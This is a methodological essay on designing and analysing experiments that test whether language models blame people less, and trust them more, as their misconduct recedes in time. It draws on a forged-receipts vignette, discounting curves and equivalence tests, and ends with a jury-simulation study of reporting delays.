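Blame falls by 20 points between the one-year and twenty-year stories when Daniel's age at the offence is fixed, and by 30 points when his present age is fixed. Both series use the same twenty-year story, so the extra 10 points must come from the one-year stories, which differ only in Daniel's age. A researcher who ran only the second series would attribute all 30 points to time.

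Even with both series, isolating the effect of elapsed time requires an assumption. Suppose each extra year of age at offence changes the rating by *a*, each extra year of present age by *p*, and each extra year of elapsed time by *t*. The series with a fixed age at offence then has a slope of *t + p*, and the series with a fixed present age has a slope of *t − a*. Adding 1 to both *t* and *a* and subtracting 1 from *p* changes neither slope, nor the predicted difference between any two stories about Daniel. More stories therefore won't help, at least if the effects are linear.

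For blame, it seems reasonable to assume that Daniel's age today is irrelevant once a judge knows how old he was at the time of the offence. That sets *p* to zero, so the series with a fixed age at offence gives the effect of time directly. The assumption is much less reasonable for trust, because older people commit fewer offences.

The effects of a person's age are probably not linear. The Psychologist describes experiments in which participants found prejudice more offensive from a middle-aged man than from a younger or an older one, and thought the older man less able to change his beliefs. The man was expressing his prejudice in the present, so his age at the offence was also his current age, and the experiments can't show which mattered.

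Judgements also change sharply around adulthood. In a YouGov poll about public figures who had made racist or sexist comments a decade earlier, between 70 and 77 per cent of Britons thought it unfair to punish someone who had been 17 or younger at the time. For someone who had been 18 or 19, only 48 per cent thought it unfair and 37 per cent thought it fair. This could produce a false result in an experiment that holds present age fixed. If the offender is 27 now, moving the offence from nine years ago to ten makes him 17 at the time instead of 18, and a sudden drop in blame at ten years would be due to his age at the offence rather than the time since.

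It is safer to make every offender well past his teens at the time of the offence. A present age of 42 is too young for long intervals, because the offender would have been ten at the time of an offence 32 years ago. With a present age of 60, he would have been 28. The matching series then starts with an offence at 28 and follows him to age 60.

### What else a longer interval suggests

Someone who hears only that Daniel forged receipts twenty years ago will assume that he has probably behaved himself since, and that he may well have regretted it or faced consequences for it.

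Language models fill in missing facts too. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini play a shopper who sees a grocery product at some price between zero and twice the normal one. When they left a blank for what the shopper had paid last time, the model filled in a higher figure if today's price was higher. It also assumed that competing products cost more. Perhaps as a result, the model's simulated demand peaked at middling prices, whereas demand in a survey of about 1,000 Americans fell as prices rose. A researcher can check what a model assumes about Daniel in the same way, by asking it to complete "Since then, Daniel has …" at each elapsed time.

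The vignette can settle most of these matters in a sentence each, although every sentence leaves something open.

| What a longer interval may suggest | Sentence that settles it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| He has stayed honest | "Employers have checked all his claims since and found nothing wrong" | Twenty checked years are better evidence than one |
| He has come to regret it | "He said this morning that he saw nothing wrong with it" | At 42, the same attitude may look more stubborn than at 23 |
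| He has paid for it | "The firm took back the money and gave him a written warning" | Whether that was enough |
| People saw such things differently then | "The staff handbook, which he had signed, described false claims as fraud" | Whether anyone took the handbook seriously |
| The evidence is weaker | "Daniel admitted that he had forged them" | Very little, if the model accepts the story |

The most important of these is clean time, the part of the interval in which Daniel is known to have done nothing similar. If employers have checked his claims ever since the offence, clean time equals elapsed time. To separate the two, the researcher writes another version that ends "The file contains nothing about his life since." Known clean time is then zero whether the offence is one year old or twenty. If trust recovers over time only in the version where employers have checked his claims, the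 model is responding to evidence of good conduct. If it recovers equally in both, either that evidence doesn't affect the model's trust or the model assumes good conduct unless told otherwise.

With an empty file, the model's rating may still reflect an assumption that most people settle down as they get older. The unrepentant version is useful because it keeps Daniel's attitude the same at every elapsed time, so on Khoury's theory he should remain equally blameworthy. If the blame rating still falls, that is about as close as an experiment can come to isolating a discount for time itself, which Carlsson found puzzling.

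Remorse and punishment need care because mentioning either can change the answer. Apologies tend to restore trust and encourage forgiveness, according to the research that Szanton et al. (2025) review, so a story that includes one should include it at every date. Mentioning a prison sentence can count against the offender. *Incarceration history and ethnic bias in hiring perceptions* reviews hiring experiments in which participants were wary of applicants who had been in prison. "He served two years" shows that he has been punished, but it also suggests that his crime was serious. A written warning has weaker negative associations.

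Choosing a suitable offence addresses changed standards better than adding a sentence to the vignette, which is one reason to use forged receipts. The year of the judgment equals the year of the offence plus the elapsed time, so a model answering today can only judge older offences if they are set in earlier years, unless the researcher asks it to pretend that today is some other date. The model's judgment could also depend on whether the story says "twenty years ago" or gives a calendar year.

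Weaker evidence for older offences is the easiest problem to control. In the vignette, Daniel confesses the same day. In a companion version, the accountant suspects that he invented the taxi rides, but Daniel denies it and nobody ever settles the matter. If blame falls with time only in the companion version, the likely reason is growing doubt about his guilt. Asking the model how likely Daniel is to have invented the rides could confirm this.

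### How much to spell out

There are good reasons not to add every one of these sentences and treat the result as the true effect of time.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, tested whether adding details to a story stops readers from assuming other differences. They gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether it was a democracy. Without added details, readers also assumed that a democracy was richer, more Christian and more likely to be an American ally. When the story described the country's alliances, trade and military strength, beliefs about alliances and trade differed less between the two versions, but beliefs about wealth and religion stayed far apart. A sentence about Daniel's clean record may therefore do little to change what the model infers about his feelings.

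An added detail can also dominate a model's decision. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, the model's simulated shoppers, unlike real ones, bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it if it cost a penny more. A model that reads "Employers have checked all his claims since" might likewise base its whole answer on that sentence. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied models that play the users of a product. They found that adding details directly relevant to the question made comparisons fairer, while less relevant details helped only sometimes and sometimes made comparisons less fair. It seems best to add the controls in the table one or two at a time, and always to run the version without them as well.

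The plain version is also worth running because it measures the leniency a user would get by typing "he did this twenty years ago" and nothing else, whatever the cause. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) gives the example of voters who react to a candidate's race entirely because of what it leads them to believe about the candidate's party. A model might likewise be more lenient at twenty years entirely because it assumes Daniel has reformed. The plain curve is therefore the first one to look at for predicting how a model will treat job applicants. The controlled versions are needed to explain the leniency and to test whether the model's judgments reflect Grandjean's view of time.

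Dafoe and colleagues had more success when they let chance decide the detail that varies. In their story, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other both the president and the democracy survive. Readers had less reason to infer anything else about the country, and their background beliefs differed much less between versions. Daniel's story could use chance too, if the sports club checked one past job for every volunteer, drawn by lot, and happened to draw the job in which he forged the receipts. The draw would explain why such an old offence came up, which should stop the model from inferring a motive such as a grudge. It cannot remove assumptions about reform, because people can change over time, however the club found the file.

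Gui and Toubia's remedy was to tell the model about the experiment. When the prompt explained that the price was random, the model's predictions came closer to people's survey answers, by between 1 per cent and more than 60 per cent depending on the model. But they wanted the model to predict other people's behaviour, whereas in a discounting experiment the model makes the judgement itself, and telling it that the interval was picked at random reveals what the researcher hopes to measure. This is worth trying as a side experiment but would be a poor choice for the main one.

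### Choosing the times

Elapsed times should roughly double at each step, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 years. One more year doubles the age of a one-year-old offence but adds only about 3% to the age of a 31-year-old one. Reoffending risk also falls fastest in the early years. Even spacing, at 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 years, would leave only one measurement in the first eight years, when trust ought to change most.

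Halving never reaches zero, so the series needs a "yesterday" version as its starting point, perhaps with one-month and six-month versions in between. Adding a 24-year version at the far end is also useful, because two points are weak evidence of a plateau. A researcher who suspects that the model applies a legal or company cut-off can add versions at six, seven, nine and ten years.

One version should not say when the offence happened, to test the model's default: "Daniel is 60. He claimed £600 in expenses …" If its rating matches the "yesterday" rating, the model treats an undated offence as recent, and a user who forgets to mention that an offence happened in 2004 will get a harsher answer than the offence deserves.

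### Choosing the offences

An experiment that used only expense fraud would say little about other misconduct. Four types make a reasonable set:

- Violence: he punches a stranger outside a pub and breaks his nose.
- Dishonesty at work: he forges the receipts.
- Offensive speech: he posts a joke mocking a colleague's stammer.
- Research fraud: he invents a fifth of the participants in a study.

The joke avoids race and party politics on purpose, given how strongly politics affected the judgments that Dawson and colleagues collected.

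These offences differ in how long their harm lasts. A broken nose heals, but a fraudulent paper can mislead other scientists for twenty years, and a post can stay online. Someone who blames the researcher more after twenty years may be responding to the damage done since the offence. Each story should therefore end the harm on the day of the offence, as the accountant did with the receipts. For example, a co-author spots the invented participants before submission, and the colleague's friend gets the post taken down within the hour.

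The offences should also be about equally serious. Otherwise, a difference between violence and fraud may only reflect how serious the acts were, since people discounted highly harmful acts less in *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments*. The simplest way to match the offences is to collect blame ratings for the "yesterday" versions and adjust the details (£600 or £6,000, a bruise or a broken nose) until the average ratings are close. Using two levels of seriousness within each type would separately show whether blame fades more slowly for more serious offences.

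The starting ratings should be well below the top of the scale. If a model gives 100 to an offence committed yesterday, it may also give 100 to the same offence at one year and at four, because the scale has no room for a higher starting rating. The curve would then look flat before it fell. Models' ratings do cluster at the top of scales. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models rate people's motives from 1 to 6. For one motive, a sense of duty, between 45 and 71 per cent of each model's answers gave the maximum on all three items.

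### Choosing the questions

Three questions cover most of what matters. The first asks how much blame Daniel deserves for what he did, from 0 to 100. The second asks, on the same scale, how far the club could rely on him as its treasurer, with sole access to the bank account. It names the role because the model would otherwise have to fill one in, and might choose a less risky one when the offence is older. The third asks the model to appoint or reject him.

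A model affects people through its decisions, but those can stay the same even when its ratings change a lot. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average of 72.0 out of 100. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three desirable ones raised it to 81.2, yet the model shortlisted all three versions every time. Daniel's trust rating could likewise rise by 20 points as his offence gets older without any decision changing. Ratings can't replace decisions in comparisons between models either, because the score that best separated shortlisted from rejected résumés ranged from 53 for one model to 73 for two others. The vignettes should therefore ask for both a rating and a decision, and present Daniel as a borderline candidate so that the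 decision could go either way.

The hiring decision also allows a comparison with human employers. *Beyond the record* reports that employers tend to overestimate the risk from a criminal record and give too little weight to the age of the offence, so a model with a flat curve might be reproducing their judgments.

Wu and Dreher's study shows why a researcher should ask for more than the verdict. In their story, a doctor bills an insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague either keeps quiet or reports it. Models mostly matched people in rating the colleague's character higher for reporting, but they differed on the motive. People rated a colleague who reported the fraud as no keener to help others than one who kept quiet (a difference of −0.01 on the six-point scale), while every model rated the one who reported it as keener, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. A model could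 similarly match the human discount curve for different reasons, such as assuming remorse where people assume only that the matter is stale. Asking how sorry Daniel is, and how likely he is to do it again, would help to reveal such differences.

Pollsters often avoid such questions because they could influence the main answer. With a model, the researcher can prevent this by asking them in separate conversations. The remorse and blame ratings then come from different conversations, so the researcher can compare their averages at each date but can't check whether individual runs with higher remorse ratings for Daniel also had lower blame ratings.

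### One story at a time or two side by side

For the main experiment, each conversation should contain one story at one elapsed time. Showing the model the one-year and twenty-year versions of Daniel's story together would instead measure whether it thinks time *should* matter once it can see that nothing else has changed.

Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical apart from the applicant's race, or apart from a hobby or neighbourhood, and allowed ties. The models always tied all four. When asked in a separate conversation what the hobby and neighbourhood comparisons were for, the models called them a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. With applications of varying quality, the models never tied all four, and mentioned a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time. Two Daniels who differ only in the age of their offence might likewise get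 identical ratings because the model recognises a test, or because it normally treats time as irrelevant, and the tie wouldn't show which. A tie would still be more informative than it is for hobbies, since ranking the Daniels differently would be defensible.

The results of side-by-side comparisons also depend on the order of the options. Roy and colleagues found that all four of their models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran's models slightly favoured whichever candidate came first. Any test that pairs two versions of Daniel's story therefore has to present them in both orders.

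A full experiment is large but manageable. Ten versions of the date, four offences, two levels of seriousness, three versions of the file's contents and three questions make 720 prompts. Running each prompt 50 times takes 36,000 conversations per model, and the second age series nearly doubles that. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests across five models, so a researcher with a similar budget might test the full set on one model and a smaller set on the rest.

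### Checking that the model noticed

A flat curve could mean that the model identified the interval but gave it no weight, or that it missed the interval. Gaebler and colleagues addressed a similar problem by asking their models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended ones more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases. For Daniel, the researcher can ask the model how long ago he made the claim and how old he was at the time. These questions belong in a separate conversation or after the rating, because a model that has just worked out the number of years may give the interval more weight. A correct answer shows that the model can find the interval in the story, but not that the interval affected the rating.

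Other questions, such as how likely it is that Daniel had forged receipts before that day and whether he knew it was wrong, should get the *same* answer at every date, because nothing that happened later can change either. Lin and colleagues measure how much the answers to such questions shift by taking the difference in how often each answer occurs in the two versions, adding up the differences and halving the total. If a model says that Daniel had done it before in 30 per cent of one-year runs and 50 per cent of twenty-year runs, the "yes" and "no" answers each differ by 0.2, so the result is 0.2. Zero means identical answers and 1 means no overlap. Random variation alone pushes the figure above zero, so the researcher should also compare two batches of the same version. If 0.2 is clearly more than the difference between those batches, the model is treating the offence, as well as the interval,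 as different in the older story.

Each vignette should also state the exact interval. Wu and Dreher gave their models two versions of the billing fraud, one recent and one in which the narrator hears about events from "some time ago". The models' ratings of the colleague's sense of duty differed by at most 0.07 points between the versions, compared with 0.34 between two groups of people who had read them. The human groups came from different places and differed in age, so the wording may not explain their gap, and nobody rated the doctor who committed the fraud. "Some time ago" could also mean three weeks or ten years, so a model that ignores it might still respond to "twenty years ago".

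## Telling decline, plateau and indifference apart

After running the vignettes, the researcher has an average blame rating for each elapsed time. Five formulas cover most of the plausible shapes these averages could form when plotted against time. In each formula, *t* is the elapsed time in years, *B(t)* is the blame rating at that time, and *B₀* is the rating of an offence that has just happened.

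| Shape | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | B(t) = B₀ | Time makes no difference |
| Exponential decline to zero | B(t) = B₀ e^(−kt) | The same fraction goes every year |
| Hyperbolic | B(t) = B₀ / (1 + kt) | The fraction lost each year shrinks, but the rating still heads for zero |
| Logarithmic | B(t) = B₀ − a ln(1 + t) | After the first few years, each doubling of the time takes off about the same number of points |
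| Exponential decline to a plateau | B(t) = P + (B₀ − P) e^(−kt) | Only the part above P fades |

Here *k* sets how fast the rating falls, *a* sets how many points the logarithmic curve loses, *P* is the height of the plateau, *e* is the constant 2.718, and *ln* is the natural logarithm. Trust normally rises with time, so the researcher fits the curves to 100 minus the trust rating.

Memory researchers use similar formulas for forgetting. *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels* (Radvansky, Parra and Doolen, 2024) compares five of them on 916 data sets and points out that a logarithmic curve eventually predicts a negative amount of memory. A logarithmic blame curve also eventually falls below zero, though it may take thousands of years to reach zero.

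### A worked fit

Suppose a model's average blame rating for Daniel's forged receipts is 80 if the forgery happened yesterday, 73 after one year, 66 after three years, and 60 after both ten and thirty years (the numbers are invented).

The last two ratings are equal, which suggests a plateau at *P* = 60. Subtracting 60 from every rating leaves the part that fades: 20, 13, 6, 0 and 0. It drops from 20 to 6 in three years, so 20e^(−3k) = 6, which gives *k* = ln(20/6)/3, or about 0.4. The fitted curve is therefore

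> B(t) = 60 + 20e^(−0.4t)

The fading part has a half-life of ln 2 / 0.4, or about 1.7 years. Of the 20 points that will fade, 10 are gone after 1.7 years and 15 after 3.5 years. The half-life doesn't apply to the other 60 points, which don't fade.

To see how easily another formula could be mistaken for this one, the researcher can fit each declining curve exactly to the ratings for yesterday and three years ago, then check its predictions for other dates.

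| | 0 years | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented ratings | 80 | 73 | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| Plateau | 80 | 73 | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| Logarithmic (a = 10.1) | 80 | 73 | 66 | 56 | 45 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.071) | 80 | 75 | 66 | 47 | 26 |
| Exponential to zero (k = 0.064) | 80 | 75 | 66 | 42 | 12 |

The four curves are within about two points of each other at one year and 48 points apart at thirty years. An experiment that stopped at three years could not distinguish a model that keeps most of its blame for life from one that drops nearly all of it. Even at ten years, the logarithmic curve is only four points below the plateau. Data from ten to thirty years distinguish these two, because the logarithmic curve loses about ten more points over that period while the plateau loses almost nothing.

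The plateau formula also has an unfair advantage because it has three adjustable numbers (*B₀*, *k* and *P*), while the decline formulas have two. Radvansky and colleagues required at least three time points for their two-number formulas. By the same reasoning, the plateau formula needs at least four for a poor fit to be possible. Statisticians usually compare such curves with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each adjustable number, so lower is better.

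The best score only shows which of the tested curves fits best. In one experiment in *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting*, a power function had the lowest AIC of four formulas, but it tended to predict too much memory after 30 minutes and too little after 24 hours. A similar error would matter here because a curve that is wrong at the longest interval gives the wrong answer about whether there is a plateau.

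A model's ratings may also not follow a smooth curve at all. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later, and a hyperbola closely fit the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But in similar choices in *Sparks of Rationality*, most models' preferences did not change with delay and reward in the orderly way that discounting requires. Neither result predicts the shape of a blame curve, because waiting for money differs from judging an old fraud, but they are a reason to plot the ratings before fitting a curve.

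### What counts as one case

The worked fit treats the five averages as exact. How far off they could be depends on what the researcher wants them to represent.

Running one prompt 50 times estimates the average rating that this version of this model gives this exact story. More runs make that estimate more precise, but they don't show how the model would rate a different forged receipt, or the same one described in different words. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes repeated answers as draws from one model's range of outputs, which are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that treating them as independent leaves the estimate unchanged but shrinks its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of repeats. With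 50 runs of each story, the reported error could be about seven times too small.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, show how little repetition can add. They gave 20 models 225 short scenarios with two defensible courses of action, and ran each scenario 30 or 50 times. The models ran at temperature zero, a setting that removes nearly all the randomness from their answers. In the median model, the correlation between runs of the same scenario was 0.985. Survey statisticians convert such a figure into a design effect:

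> design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario and *n* is the number of runs. With 30 runs the design effect is 1 + 0.985 × 29, or about 29.6. Dividing the 6,750 answers by 29.6 gives about 228, hardly more than the number of scenarios. At ordinary temperatures the same formula applies, but the answers vary more, so each extra run adds more information.

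A discount curve has one advantage here. It compares each story with itself at another date, so it doesn't matter that some stories are worse than others. What matters is how much the *discount* differs between stories. If the discount has a standard deviation of τ across stories, and single ratings of one story have a standard deviation of σ from run to run, then the average discount between two dates has this standard error:

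> SE = √( τ²/S + 2σ²/(S × R) )

*S* is the number of stories and *R* the number of runs per story at each date. Extra runs shrink only the second term. With invented values of τ = 8 and σ = 10:

| Stories | Runs per story at each date | Conversations | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 800 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 10 | 800 | 1.4 |

Multiplying the runs by twenty barely reduces the error, whereas spreading the original 800 conversations over more stories halves it. This is a reason to change the earlier design, which had only eight basic stories (four offences at two levels of seriousness), each with 50 runs per prompt. Forty stories with ten runs per prompt would need the same 36,000 conversations.

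The analysis then has to treat stories as a random factor, meaning as a sample from all the stories the researcher might have written. For two dates, the usual model is

> rating = (b + uₛ) + (d + vₛ)x + error

where *x* is 0 for the recent version and 1 for the old one, *b* is the average recent rating and *d* the average change. The terms *uₛ* and *vₛ* are the amounts by which story *s* departs from those two averages. Researchers often leave out *vₛ*, which amounts to assuming that every story gets the same discount, and so they can end up with an error that is too small again. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives code for such models, and notes that averaging the runs first is a sound alternative when the design is balanced. For Daniel that means working out one old-minus-recent difference per story and analysing the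 40 differences.

None of this helps if the 40 stories are near copies of each other. Changing a taxi to a train does not make a new case. Four types of offence also cannot represent misconduct in general, so a finding about violence or research fraud applies only to the offences tested.

The same caution applies to the number of models. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. The count can also be misleading. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models but effectively had 19, because Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical sets of answers on all 214 scenarios that both could answer.

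### Testing for a decline without choosing a formula

A researcher who only wants to know whether blame falls with time, whatever the curve, can use order-constrained regression, which tests the whole sequence of dates at once. Comparing every pair of dates is less reliable. Ten dates make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about two of them would show a "significant" difference even if time had no effect. *Overview and evaluation of various frequentist test statistics using constrained statistical inference* (Keck, Mayer and Rosseel, 2022) explains how order-constrained regression avoids this problem.

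The method first finds the set of values that never rises over time and is closest to the observed averages. Suppose the averages at five dates are 80, 73, 64, 66 and 60. Because 66 is higher than 64, the method replaces both with their average, 65, and would keep merging neighbours if that created another rise. The squared distances from the averages add up to 2 for the resulting fit of 80, 73, 65, 65 and 60, compared with 251 for a flat line at the overall mean of 68.6.

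Vanbrabant, Van De Schoot and Rosseel (2015), in *Constrained statistical inference*, describe two tests to run in sequence. The first compares the ordered fit with the unrestricted averages, to see whether the rise from 64 to 66 is too large to put down to chance. If it is, the ratings don't simply decline and the procedure stops. If it isn't, the second test compares the ordered fit with the flat line, using

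> F̄ = (RSS_flat − RSS_ordered) / s²

where RSS is the sum of squared distances between the individual ratings and the fitted values, and *s²* is the ordinary scatter of ratings around their averages. A large F̄ counts against the flat line.

Stating the expected order in advance makes the test more sensitive. In simulations by Vanbrabant and colleagues with five groups and a medium-sized effect, this cut the number of cases needed per group from 40 to 23. But the result depends mostly on the first and last averages, so the test will usually report a decline if the rating for thirty-year-old misconduct is well below the rating for yesterday's, even if something odd happens in between. The test also can't distinguish an early drop followed by a plateau (80, 60, 60, 60, 60) from a steady fall of five points at every step, because the ratings never rise in either case.

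### Showing that a model ignores time

Researchers often test for an effect of time by fitting a straight line and checking whether its slope differs significantly from zero. For the five averages in the worked fit, the line falls by half a point a year, with a p value of about 0.17. If time made no difference, chance would produce a slope at least that steep about one time in six. The slope is therefore not significant by the usual standard, even though the ratings fell by 20 points. Five averages are very few, and a straight line is the wrong shape for a rating that drops early and then stops.

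Researchers often mistakenly read "not significant" as "no effect". Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that such a result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one.

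No study can show that a discount is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter, provided that the researcher has decided beforehand what would matter. Call that margin Δ. The procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that blame falls by Δ or more and one against the possibility that it rises by Δ or more. Rejecting both leaves only changes smaller than Δ. For paired stories the two statistics are

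> t₁ = (D + Δ) / SE and t₂ = (D − Δ) / SE

where *D* is the average fall and *SE* its standard error. An equivalent rule, at the 5 per cent level, is that the 90 per cent confidence interval for *D* must lie entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

Suppose that blame falls by an average of 1 point between one year and twenty, that the fall has a standard deviation of 8 across stories, and that the margin is 5 points. With 8 stories, the 90 per cent interval for the average fall runs from −4.4 to 6.4. The slope is not significant, but a fall of 6 points remains possible, so the result is inconclusive. With 40 stories, the interval runs from −1.1 to 3.1. The slope is still not significant, but the researcher can rule out an average change of 5 points or more in either direction.

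The choice of margin should be justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points when comparing eight models in one tier, because the gap between that tier and another was 30 to 48 points. For blame, the margin could be guided by how much human judgments shift. People in Los Angeles moved about a tenth of the way towards neutral for acts in the distant past, which would be 8 points from a rating of 80. A margin of 5 points would rule out even a somewhat smaller discount. The comparison is rough because they used a different scale and judged much older acts.

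With enough data, a change can be both statistically significant and negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, detected a difference between the languages for four models, but every difference was at most 4.8 percentage points, well within the 10-point margin. Large experiments on models will often produce results like this, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), with more than 11,000 paired trials, reports the tightest margin its data can support instead of a pass or fail. In the 40-story example, that margin is 3.1 points, so readers who think a 4-point discount would matter can see that the data exclude it.

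To conclude that a model ignores time, the researcher should compare the rating for misconduct committed yesterday with the rating at every other date, because a rating that dips at five years and recovers by thirty would pass a test of only the first and last dates. An equivalence test can also establish a plateau. If the ratings at ten and thirty years are equivalent within 5 points, blame has levelled off between those dates, which rules out the ten-point fall on the logarithmic curve.

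### Grave offences and the top of the scale

A model that rates every version of a killing at 100 will pass any equivalence test, even if its ratings are the same only because the scale goes no higher.

Researchers compare offences through the time-by-offence interaction, which is the fall in blame for one offence minus the fall for another. Suppose that on a scale with no upper limit, a model would take 20 points off both a fraud and a killing after twenty years. These ratings are also invented:

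| | Yesterday | 20 years ago | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, unlimited scale | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Fraud, 0–100 scale | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Killing, unlimited scale | 115 | 95 | 20 |
| Killing, 0–100 scale | 100 | 95 | 5 |

The true interaction is zero, but the recorded one is 15 points. If the killing had started at 125, its recorded rating would have been 100 at both dates, and the model would seem not to discount it. This artefact is a problem because it resembles a real finding that people discount highly harmful acts less.

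In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had people and several older models rate behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4. GPT-4o mini gave −4 on all ten runs both to someone who shook a baby so hard that it nearly died and to a morgue employee who ate his pizza off a dead body. People's average ratings were −3.49 and −2.82, and their ratings varied widely. Because the model rated both acts at the bottom of the scale, its ratings could not show whether it regards the first as worse. They also could not show a discount for either act unless the discount was large enough to lift the rating off the bottom.

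The first check is to report how many ratings are at the limit of the scale at each date. If many are, the researcher needs a different kind of question.

Paired choices have no upper limit. *Utility Engineering* looks for the amount of later money that a model values as much as $1,000 now, and its method adapts well to fraud. The researcher asks the model whether a £600 fraud twenty years ago or a fraud of some other amount yesterday deserves more blame, and varies the second amount until the model picks each about half the time. If this happens at £250, the model blames the old £600 fraud about as much as a £250 fraud committed yesterday. For an old killing, the researcher can find which recent offences the model ranks above and below it.

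The order of the options can distort such choices, as it can with paired résumés. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They tested every pairing of violations in each of 30 combinations of model and severity level. In 26 of the 30, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or whether there was a consistent one. Averaging over severity levels and both orders produced consistent rankings for four of the five models, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Researchers should therefore report the results for each order separately as well as together.

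Another option is an open-ended scale, such as "If forging £600 of receipts yesterday scores 10, what does this score?" Psychologists have long used this method to measure sensations, with mixed success. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* reports that laboratories measuring how perceived loudness grows with intensity obtained exponents from 0.24 to 0.85. Scores depend heavily on the set-up, so they are comparable only when the prompt wording is the same.

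Asking for a prison sentence in months gives the model a wider range of answers than a 0-to-100 scale, at least until it reaches a life sentence. But punishment is a different judgment from blame, and a model might answer zero for an old fraud because it believes the legal time limit has passed. The prompt should state that no time limit applies.

Even without a ceiling, an interaction between offence and elapsed time can depend on whether the decline is measured in points or as a proportion. If blame falls from 80 to 60 for one offence and from 40 to 30 for another, the first drop is twice as large in points, but both are drops of a quarter. Researchers should make that choice in the plan, before anyone sees the ratings.

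### Refusals, round numbers and opposite curves

Some runs produce no rating. In the English part of the study by Didenko and colleagues, 2,658 answers (1.8 per cent) were unusable. Only 51 of these were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable. The researchers left the unusable answers out, then checked whether filling them in with the most common answer changed the results.

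Leaving out refusals is riskier when time is the variable, because a model might refuse to judge a recent assault more often than an old one. If the runs that end in refusal would have given the harshest ratings, the recent average comes out too low and the curve too flat. Researchers should report refusals at each date and calculate the lowest and highest possible averages. If a tenth of the runs end in refusal and the others average 70, the true average lies between 63 (counting every refusal as 0) and 73 (counting every refusal as 100).

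Round-number answers can make a gradual decline look like a threshold. A model that answers only in multiples of ten, with little randomness, may give 80 for misconduct up to eight years old and 70 for anything older, even though its assessment was falling gradually throughout. Using many different stories helps, because they will not all cross the rounding point after the same number of years. If the developer gives access to the probabilities behind an answer, researchers can use those instead, as Wasson and colleagues did for their paired choices. The probabilities show a shift from 80 towards 70 before the answer changes. However, Wasson and colleagues had to read them before the model did any reasoning, and a model that reasons first may reach a different judgment.

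Averaging over models can hide a result or invent one. If one model's blame falls from 80 to 60 over twenty years and another's rises from 60 to 80, their average is 70 at both dates and an equivalence test on it will find that time makes no difference. The average can also have a shape that belongs to neither model. Suppose that one follows 80e^(−0.4t), so its blame fades to nothing, while the other stays at 80. Their average is

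> 40 + 40e^(−0.4t)

which is a perfect decline to a plateau at 40. The same thing can happen within one model if it discounts some stories completely and others not at all. *All for one or some for all?* sets out a way to evaluate an ordered hypothesis for each person separately. Applied to each model and each story, it would show how many of them actually decline.

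## Model jurors and allegations reported 5, 20 or 35 years later

The closest published experiment to the one outlined above is in *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had three language models act as jurors in a fictional sexual assault case and varied whether the accuser waited 5, 20 or 35 years to report the assault (the reporting delay).

The materials came from an experiment that Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo (2023) ran on 752 people and described in *Mock-Jurors’ Judgements in a Sexual Assault Case*. Each juror reads an eight-page transcript with instructions, opening and closing statements and witness testimony. The transcript has 24 versions, which cover every combination of the three delays, the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist) and the number of accusers (one or five).

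Sun and colleagues gave every version to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received each version 32 times, in separate conversations, which produced 2,304 responses in total. In each run, the model first answered nine questions on topics such as the accuser's credibility, then rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and gave a verdict.

All three models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Nobody seems to have repeated the delay experiment on newer ones. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) also simulates jurors, but it varies the defendant's statement, the defendant's background and the jurors' profiles.

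### How much the delay mattered

Sun and colleagues report the verdicts as odds ratios. Their regression coefficients are precise enough to work back to the number of guilty verdicts, out of 256 runs for each model at each delay:

| | 5 years | 20 years | 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 103 (40%) | 92 (36%) | 78 (30%) |
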